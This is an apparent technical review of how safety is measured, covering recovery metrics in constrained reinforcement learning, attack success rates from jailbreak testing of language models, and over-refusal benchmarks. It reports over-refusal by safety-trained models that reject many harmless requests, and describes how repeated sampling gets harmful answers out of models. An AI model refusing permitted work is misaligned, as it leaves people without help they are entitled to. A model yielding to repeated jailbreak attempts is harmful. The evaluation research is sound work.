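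CSPO responds to the size of the present violation instead. Let g be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, and ∇g its gradient, the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises the cost fastest. If the cost changed in a straight line, the smallest change that would bring the policy to the limit would be

Δθ = −g ∇g / ‖∇g‖²,

where θ stands for the parameters and ‖∇g‖ for the steepness of the cost. The length of this change is g/‖∇g‖, so a steep cost needs only a small step. CSPO therefore adds the penalty

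(α/2) × max(g, 0)² / ‖∇g‖²

to what the algorithm minimises. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove. The penalty disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

Belouadah and colleagues introduced three recovery metrics along with the algorithm. Write Cₖ for the average cost per episode in epoch k of training, d for the cost limit and J for the average reward. The metrics are

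violation frequency = share of epochs with Cₖ > d,

time to safety = e − s, for a violation that begins at epoch s and ends at epoch e,

reward preservation = J after recovery / J before recovery.

Each run lasted 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, and the violation frequency covers the last 350 epochs. For each of the nine tasks, the table gives the mean time to safety in epochs over five seeds, followed in brackets by the number of epochs over the limit. Bold marks the lowest figure of each kind in a row. The CUP method improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards safe policies.

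| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | CUP | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | **3.1** (**66**) | 4.1 (116) | 7.1 (112) | 6.5 (144) | 9.3 (98) | 21.5 (215) |
| PointButton | **3.7** (104) | 5.2 (145) | 5.1 (**83**) | 5.0 (125) | 12.2 (126) | 9.5 (130) |
| CarGoal | **4.2** (**117**) | 4.4 (135) | 7.2 (141) | 6.1 (148) | 9.9 (118) | 39.5 (201) |
| CarButton | **4.5** (116) | 5.0 (142) | 11.8 (214) | 12.3 (**108**) | 10.4 (161) | 11.4 (210) |
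| Ant | 5.2 (123) | **4.6** (139) | 14.0 (**122**) | 8.9 (135) | 21.4 (125) | 24.0 (150) |
| Humanoid | 4.9 (101) | **4.2** (135) | 9.7 (140) | 6.5 (124) | 6.3 (**36**) | 8.1 (79) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (**40**) | **3.2** (84) | 26.3 (110) | 9.3 (118) | 30.5 (90) | 35.7 (117) |
| Hopper | **2.3** (**13**) | 3.0 (129) | 20.7 (83) | 9.5 (114) | 23.7 (91) | 14.1 (111) |
| Swimmer | **4.4** (**20**) | 5.2 (25) | 8.7 (28) | 12.8 (116) | 38.5 (94) | 77.5 (50) |

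(The paper calls the bracketed figure the number of violations, but it must count epochs. On PointGoal, 112 separate violations by PPO-Lagrangian at 7.1 epochs each would take almost 800 epochs, and a run has only 500.)

CSPO has the shortest time to safety on six of the nine tasks and the fewest epochs over the limit on five. Only APPO, which also adds a squared penalty but doesn't adjust it for steepness, ever recovers faster than CSPO. The difference between their recovery times is larger than the spread between seeds on only three tasks, and APPO is faster on one of those, HalfCheetah. CSPO's advantage is clearer in epochs over the limit, since it spent fewer than APPO on all nine tasks. A paper that reported only time to safety would suggest that adjusting for steepness contributes little.

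In Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian finished with almost the same cost, 24.5 and 24.3, and each spent about 122 epochs over the limit. Dividing those epochs by each method's time to safety gives roughly 24 short violations for CSPO and 9 long ones for PPO-Lagrangian. Final cost and violation frequency don't capture this difference, which is one reason to measure recovery time.

On Humanoid, the winner depends on which recovery metric is used. APPO recovered fastest, in 4.2 epochs compared with 6.3 for CUP, but CUP was over the limit for only 36 epochs, compared with 135 for APPO. Dividing epochs over the limit by recovery time gives about 32 violations for APPO and about 6 for CUP. Most people would probably prefer CUP's record.

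On HalfCheetah, a different method wins on each of three measures. APPO recovered fastest, and CSPO spent the fewest epochs over the limit. FOCOPS did badly on both measures but finished with a cost of 20.3 and the highest reward of the three, at 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO and 1,771 for APPO. Among these three, FOCOPS would therefore win under the usual rule of picking the method with the best reward within the limit. That is a reasonable choice if training takes place in a simulator.

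Reward preservation rarely differs much between methods. It is between 0.94 and 1.07 in 46 of the 54 combinations of method and task. Four of the other eight are on CarButton, where rewards are close to zero and the ratio is hard to interpret. Rewards there can also be negative, as with PPO-PID, which finished at −1.36. If a policy's reward fell from −1 to −2 during a recovery, its reward preservation would be 2, which would look like an improvement.

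### Why CSPO is sometimes slower

Belouadah and colleagues explain CSPO's slower recoveries by the steepness of the cost. Where a small change to the policy changes the cost a great deal, CSPO takes small steps so as not to overshoot and lose reward. To check this, they sorted CSPO's violations on three tasks by steepness and compared the flattest 30% with the steepest 30%:

| Task | Time to safety, flat | Time to safety, steep | Reward preservation, flat | Reward preservation, steep |
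|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.2 | 7.5 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

These are the three tasks where APPO was faster, and CSPO did take longer where the cost was steep. But the figures cover only CSPO, so they don't show that steepness explains the gap between the two methods. APPO might also be slower where the cost is steep. The claim about reward has less support, because CSPO kept about 99% or more of its reward on the steep violations, but APPO kept practically all of its reward on the same tasks.

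Recovery speed also depends on α, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for walking, running and swimming tasks. When they varied it on PointGoal, a larger α sped up recovery but temporarily lowered reward. Methods may therefore differ in time to safety partly because their settings sacrifice different amounts of reward.

CSPO's designers also chose the metrics on which it does well, so the results call for some caution. They could have tried several definitions and kept the one that favoured CSPO most, though nothing suggests that they did. But a method with a new aim may need a new metric. CSPO is meant to reduce swings around the limit, which the older metric, the cost at the end of training, can't detect. The new definitions are also easy to apply to any method's training record, and the results include the tasks where APPO was faster. The most helpful check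 would be for another group to compute the same metrics for methods it didn't design.

### Failures that choose themselves

Recovery time is measured only when something goes wrong, so a method that never fails has none. Leaving its cell in the results table blank removes the safest method from the comparison, whereas recording a zero would at least rank it first.

Averaging only over failures can also rank methods wrongly when every method fails sometimes. Suppose two robots each face 100 disturbances, of which 90 are easy and 10 are hard. The first robot fails every time and recovers in 2 steps from the easy ones and 50 from the hard ones, so its mean recovery time is 6.8 steps. The second fails only on the hard ones and recovers in 40 steps, so its mean is 40. That is almost six times as long, even though the second robot does better on every disturbance. It scores worse because its average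 includes only hard disturbances.

A published case shows the opposite. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares two versions of a method in which a recovery policy takes over when the main policy leaves a set region. Both versions share a recovery policy, but only the full version uses the success or failure of recoveries to guide the main policy's learning. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the recovery policy recovered from 91.3% of the full version's exits and 70.4% of the other version's. Since the recovery policy was the same, the full version must have left the region in places where recovery was easier.

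The full version also left the region 2.1 to 4.2 times less often, depending on the robot. If that range holds for Ant, exits that ended in failure were roughly 7 to 14 times rarer, a much larger difference than the difference in recovery rates. This example comes from one training run per version. With two other robots, where the recovery policy was reliable, both versions had nearly the same recovery rate.

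One solution is to start every method from the same unsafe states. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which adds a safety monitor to robots that learn by imitation, does this with three versions of its recovery controller. Each version started from the same 200 unsafe states and had up to 200 steps to recover from each one. The simplest version recovered in 20% of cases and took 170 steps on average, the second recovered in 35% and averaged 67 steps, and the complete version recovered in every case and averaged 2 steps.

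Even here, the average time covers only some of the cases. If each of the second version's failures had counted as 200 steps, its average would have been at least 130, so the figure of 67 must exclude them. The order of the three is still clear because success and speed improve together. But on the average alone, a controller that recovered quickly from a few easy states and never from the rest would look fast.

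Shared starting states also have the drawback that someone has to choose them, and a good method might rarely reach them in use. Such a test measures the ability to recover, but total harm also depends on how often the method has to recover.

Violations that haven't ended when the record stops cause a similar problem, because time to safety can't be calculated without the epoch at which the violation ended. On CarButton, PPO-PID had an average cost of 32.7 over the last 100 epochs, so some of its runs may never have got back under the limit. Leaving out such violations would shorten its average recovery time by excluding the cases where it failed to recover.

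### Recovery after conditions change

For a system in use, an evaluator can avoid conditioning on failure by starting the clock at the disturbance. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents whose surroundings switch from one set of conditions to another. If vₜ is 1 when step t has a violation and 0 otherwise, and the switches come at steps τ₁ to τ_K, the early violation rate is

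(1/K) Σₖ (1/H) Σₜ vₜ,

where the inner sum runs over the H steps that follow switch k. The paper sets H to 1,000. A second metric covers steps 3,000 to 5,000 after each switch, and a third takes the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. All three have a value for an agent that never fails, which is zero.

Systems can rank differently in the two windows. Suppose one system has 200 violations in the first 1,000 steps after every switch and none later, while another has violations in 5% of steps throughout. The first has the higher early rate, 20% against 5%, and the lower late rate, 0% against 5%. Which system has fewer violations overall depends on how often conditions switch. With a switch every 2,000 steps, the first system has 200 violations per switch and the second has 100. With a switch every 10,000 steps, the first still has 200, but the second has 500.

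Frequent switches also make recovery harder to measure, because another switch may occur before a window closes. The paper acknowledges that its metrics then describe behaviour after a switch in general, not recovery from one isolated change.

### Language models that turn back

A language model recovers when it has begun an unsafe answer and then refuses to continue. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) test this by starting models partway through harmful answers that another model wrote. They check the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for stock refusal phrases. Repeating the test further into the answers gives a curve of the refusal rate against the length of the unsafe text.

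Models that refuse nearly every harmful request at the start seldom refused once they were well into an answer. Models with extra training to refuse midway did better at first, but their refusal rate fell to about 40% after 500 tokens. The paper's own safeguard, which checks the model's internal signals as it writes, stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens. Testing only the start of an answer would miss most of these differences.

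Since every model starts from the same unsafe text, a model can't improve its score by failing only in easy cases. But that text may be an opening the model would rarely write itself. The score is also the same whether the model refuses after 25 tokens or after 500, by which time the answer may already contain most of the harmful information. And a search for stock phrases can count a model as safe if it writes "I cannot" and then continues the harmful answer, or as unsafe if it switches to a harmless answer without using one of the phrases.

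## Attack success rates: attempts, judges and cut-offs

Miscounts like these matter most for the attack success rate (ASR), the usual metric when testers try to break a language model's safety training. ASR is the share of harmful requests for which the testers get an answer that a judge counts as harmful. They usually get these answers by using an attack, which is any technique for making a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A lower rate makes the model look safer and the attack look weaker.

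### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, that figure describes the people in the trial, but doctors use it to estimate survival among future patients. An ASR of 65% likewise describes one set of requests and answers, but researchers use it to estimate the chance that the attack would succeed on any request of the kind they care about.

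That probability has no definite value until someone has settled four things:

- which answers count as harmful
- which population of requests the test stands for
- what the attacker knows and may do
- how several attempts at one request combine into a single success or failure.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

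An ASR can be invalid because some of the test requests aren't harmful. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break the relevant company policy if answered. Answering the other nine raises a model's ASR without making it less safe, and refusing them may be over-refusal.

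In most papers, the ASR is a share of requests, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the name for the share of individual attempts that succeed, and separately reports the share of test scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but a persistent automated search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios about cyberattacks, influence operations and other harms, compared with fewer than half of those about biology and chemistry. The share of attempts alone would have hidden most of this difference.

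### One attempt or many

The arithmetic is the same as for violations in test episodes. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 1%, that is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a new attack had an ASR of 0.89 against one model and an older attack had 0.31. The new attack's rate was based on choosing from 392 answers to each request, while the older attack's rate was based on a single answer. The two rates estimate different things, so comparing them can't show which attack is more effective.

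Attacks can also look more effective than they are if the baseline gets fewer attempts. A large study of 17 attacks made about 50 attempts per request with each attack, but sent the plain baseline requests only once. The best attack on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, had a success rate of 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each plain request 50 times, with its answers set to be highly random, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.05 gap means little, but the repeated plain requests also scored higher than most of the other attacks, which had been below 0.6.

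The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that model X fails with probability 1% on every request, while model Y fails with probability 50% on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. After K attempts, their rates are

X: 1 − 0.99ᴷ

Y: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5ᴷ).

| Attempts per request | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00%** | 5.00% |
| 10 | **9.56%** | 9.99% |
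| 11 | 10.47% | **10.00%** |
| 100 | 63.40% | **10.00%** |

Bold marks the safer model. Y looks worse up to 10 attempts, and X looks worse from 11.

Y's ASR is lower because its failures are concentrated in a few requests. If its average failure rate of 5% were the same for every request, its ASR after 10 attempts would be 40% instead of 10%. Under CVaR, by contrast, concentrating the same total cost in a few episodes makes a method look worse.

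Which model is safer depends on whether people ask once or keep trying. If a million people each make one harmful request, X gives about 10,000 harmful answers and Y about 50,000. But someone who keeps trying can get X to answer almost any harmful request, while Y never answers nine-tenths of them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for this effect in real models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any attack, to five safety-trained models. For each request, they collected one answer with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 with it on.

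| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Same, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | **0.3%** | **17.9%** |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when each model gave one answer per request. With repeated sampling, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to fewer requests at first, but Qwen did so for fewer after about 1,000 samples per request. No other pair changed places between the two columns. The size of the gaps changed much more than the order. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 differed by only two requests out of 313 on one answer each, a negligible gap, but by 37 percentage points after 10,000 samples per request.

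Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that models with similar scores on a few answers per request could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. But Broadwater counts incoherent answers as failures, so part of the difference may come from how often the models write nonsense.

The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using 159 requests. One attack had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher ASR by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its ASR was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other attack. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the other attack still had the higher ASR after 1,000 attempts.

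Feng and colleagues explain the difference in growth by how the success probability varies across requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero, so the rate grows slowly. (The paper states this the wrong way round at one point, but its formula is clear.)

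This lets testers estimate the rate at 1,000 attempts from only 100, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, had an average error of 12 points. It treats any request that has not yet succeeded as one that never will. But a request with a true success probability of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all of the first 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of failing all 1,000. The Beta distribution would fail for a model like Y, because it gives every request some chance of success and so predicts that the ASR will eventually approach 100%.

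Real attempts are seldom independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, notes that near-copies of one prompt, varied prompts and prompts that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Repeating one prompt a thousand times may therefore reveal less than testing the same request in the words of a thousand different people.

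### When the judge is wrong

So far, the judge has always been right. Let a be the true rate of harmful answers. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, a fraction a of the answers is harmful and 1 − a is harmless, so

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

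Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can separate two equally safe systems. Both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. With the first system, it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones. With the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The expected rates are

first system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

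Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't prevent a misleading comparison. The first system could even look safer than the second while being much less safe. If its true rate rose to 0.7, its expected ASR would be only 0.58.

If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, their measured order will be correct, apart from chance. The expected measured gap is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap, so it shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a collection of country-specific tests, reports a simulation consistent with this. Randomly changing the judge's labels, at roughly the error rates seen in practice, left the model ranking almost intact, with average rank correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. The simulation doesn't rule out errors that favour one model, which could change the order.

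Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. Unless the judges' criteria for harm differed, at least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

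False alarms matter more as models get safer. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests would have an expected ASR of 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged answers would be harmless. If a new training method cut the true rate to 0.1%, the expected ASR would fall only to 5.1%, so a tenfold improvement would look minor.

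The more attempts are made on each request, the more a judge's false alarms inflate the attack success rate (ASR), because one false alarm is enough to count the attack as successful. If the judge wrongly flags a random 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts per request.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each and without any attack. A word list that counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave an attack success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions gave 50%. An informal check by hand suggested about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

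The same doubt applies to the 10,000 answers per request that Angell and colleagues collected. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a rate of 63%, about what Qwen2.5-7B scored. But Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9%, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge was much less accurate on the other models' answers, most of their failures were real.

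Judges may well be worse on some models than others. The March 2026 study *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this against 6,642 answers that people had labelled. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges did little better than guessing on average. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Google model. In one comparison of attacks, the one with the highest ASR, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, fell to last place after a correction for false alarms.

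These results overstate how often judges err in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also leaves out harmful answers that the other judge missed, so correcting an attack success rate with these labels can lower it but never raise it.

A language model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, because its output is partly random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack on a request as successful only if the judge called the response harmful ten times out of ten. If the judge does so with probability 0.9 each time, the attack passes this test only 35% of the time. ASRs were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, but the ranking of the attacks didn't change. With the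 judge's randomness turned off, the rates didn't fall. The test set had only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move a rate by 10 points.

### Eight judges on the same answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on judges and also surveys 76 papers on attack tests. The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, once with a weaker attack and once with a stronger one. Eight automated judges each assessed all 2,080 answers. One researcher labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand and counted 48 as harmful.

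For the weaker attack, the table gives each model's ASR, the number of harmful answers each judge missed and the number of false alarms. The last four judges are all GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, given different instructions.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
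| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| Scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| Yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| Scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| Yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama-2 and Llama-3 are about equally safe according to the human labels. Six of the judges give the same result, with gaps of less than one percentage point. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, and OpenAI Moderation does the reverse. Of these two gaps, only the one from OpenAI Moderation is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

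The published counts are detailed enough to work out the error rates of these two judges for each model:

| Judge | TPR, Llama-2 | TPR, Llama-3 | FPR, Llama-2 | FPR, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 77% | 38% | 1.2% | 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 32% | 23% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

The HarmBench classifier favours Llama-3 because it missed 16 of that model's 26 harmful answers, 14 of them to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation has the opposite effect because it wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers. Of those, 32 were refusals by the word list's criterion, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation classifies the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

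Accuracy would hide all this. OpenAI Moderation classified 92% of the answers correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would have classified 95% correctly.

The cut-off can also change the ASR. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gives an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gives 1.3%. Another GPT-4o judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off because most of its ratings were at one end of the scale or the other.

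The judge's rate of 4.6% exactly matches the rate in the human labels for both models combined. But the judge missed 16 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones, so a third of the answers it flagged were harmless. A judge whose overall rate matches human labels can still be unreliable on individual answers, and its errors may not cancel out on another model.

Not every disagreement is an error. Llama-3 once answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, which two judges flagged as violent and two others treated as a parody. The error rates also depend on the rule behind the human labels. For severe requests, such as those about weapons, an answer with steps counts as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. A different rule would give different error rates for all eight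 judges.

The labels also come from one person, who couldn't check every claim in the answers. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and all the requests come from one English collection. With only 22 harmful answers from one model and 26 from the other, the TPRs above are rough. The experiment shows that two judges in common use can disagree about which model is weaker, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens with current models.

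All eight judges agreed on one comparison. On both models, the stronger attack's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the weaker one's, depending on the judge and the model, which is too large a gap for any plausible amount of judge error to reverse.

### How stable model rankings are

For anyone choosing between alignment methods, the ranking of models matters more than the ranking of attacks, and it seems to be the more stable of the two. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with three judges. The choice of judge moved one attack from first place to last. Its ASR was 96.0% with the word list and 2.7% with the language model judge, partly because many of the answers only restated the request. Averaged over the eight attacks, however, the models came out in the same order every time:

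| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | **45%** | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | **15%** | 18% | 28% |
| Language model | **10%** | 23% | 47% |

They also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by changing the number of attempts. When the first attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one, the first had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. With up to five answers each, the second led 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of the reversal.

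Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge and the answers the same and changed only the judge's instructions. The judge assessed six models' answers to 400 requests using twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's attack success rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that range came from rewording instructions of the same type.

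DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all twelve versions, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. The order changed among the models in between. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under one version (5.8% against 7.9%) but less safe under another (16.8% against 15.0%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, which may have helped or hurt its score. The rank correlation between pairs of versions averaged 0.89.

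Most of this instability comes from requests about copyright, which made up a quarter of the total. The attack success rate on these requests varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The versions differed mainly in when they counted text close to a protected work as harmful, which matters to a publisher but hardly to someone worried about weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so it isn't clear which version was most accurate.

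These studies suggest that a large gap between two models usually remains when the judge changes, but a gap of a few points often doesn't. This is a problem for current comparisons because well-defended models tend to have low attack success rates, and so the gaps between them tend to be small.

### Making two rates comparable

The easiest improvement is to state what counts as a successful attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all want papers to do. For an automated judge, this includes its version, instructions and cut-off, since changing any of them can change the attack success rate.

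*EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the ASR at each, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend giving the plain requests as many attempts as the attack. Even then, the effort can differ, because some attacks do much more computing for each answer.

For the judge, the most useful check is to have people label a sample of answers from each model and report the error rates separately. If those rates are known, the formula for the expected ASR can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

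a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 contains about five harmful ones, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. Human labelling is more efficient when it concentrates on answers that the judges disagree about. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 that were harmful according to the human labels. Some unanimous cases should still be labelled, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

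Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one judge when comparing models. If two judges disagree about which model is weaker, as the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation did, readers at least learn that the answer depends on the judge.

Measuring rare failures still takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighted the results to match the original. This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

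## Refusal rates and the cost of refusing harmless requests

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of 0% and refuses 100% of harmful requests. No other model can beat it on either measure, even though it also refuses harmless requests, such as translating a menu. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call such a model perfectly harmless but completely useless.

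A fair comparison of alignment methods needs both the harmful compliance rate, measured on harmful requests, and the over-refusal rate, measured on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model can also give a harmless answer to a harmful request, for example by correcting a false premise, so the harmful compliance rate isn't simply 100% minus the refusal rate on harmful requests.

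### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so their refusal rates on a random sample of harmless requests would differ little. Testers instead use harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless requests by hand, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others cover violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. They also changed a few words in these requests to make 200 harmful ones, which help identify models that answer everything.

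XSTest hand-labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. For example, a response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time is a partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partially refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%, and it also refused all but one of the harmful requests. Mistral-7B hardly ever refused a harmless request, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests.

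Counting partial refusals can change which of two models appears to refuse more. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters and Llama 2 fully refused 44%, a difference of two questions. With partial refusals included, GPT-4 refused 56% and Llama 2 refused 80%.

By 2024, new models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce a larger and harder set. One model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five that sounded risky but should be safe to answer. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. If they rejected one, a model without safety training answered it, and the request could still be included if the three models judged the answer safe. The resulting set has 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000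 that at least three leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests.

The hard subset separates good models well, but it exaggerates how often they refuse in ordinary use. The selection can also affect rankings. Llama-2-70b refused slightly fewer requests than the two smaller Llama-2 models on the full set but more on the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues suspect that the way they built the subset caused this. The hard subset may also contain some requests that models are right to refuse. Cui and colleagues roughly estimate that up to about 2% of the requests that pass the vote, or some 1,400 of the 80,000, could be harmful. Leading models are most likely to refuse the harmful requests, so these could make up a much larger share of the hard subset.

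### Two safety-trained models with the same perfect score

A February 2026 test shows how much a refusal score can hide. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions given extra safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1. They gave each model 100 explicitly harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest harm score. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest.

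| Model | Safe on direct harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | **1.6%** |
| SafePATH | **100%** | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | **100%** | 36.4% |

SafePATH and STAR-1 both score 100% in the first column, but a model that refused every request would too. Of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, SafePATH refused 103 and STAR-1 refused 91, while the original model refused only 4.

### The audit of 21 models

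Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates across 21 models in May 2026. They collected over seven million answers to requests from XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of text about demographic groups, and two language models judged each answer. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | **0.04%** | 13.79% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17% | **0.00%** |
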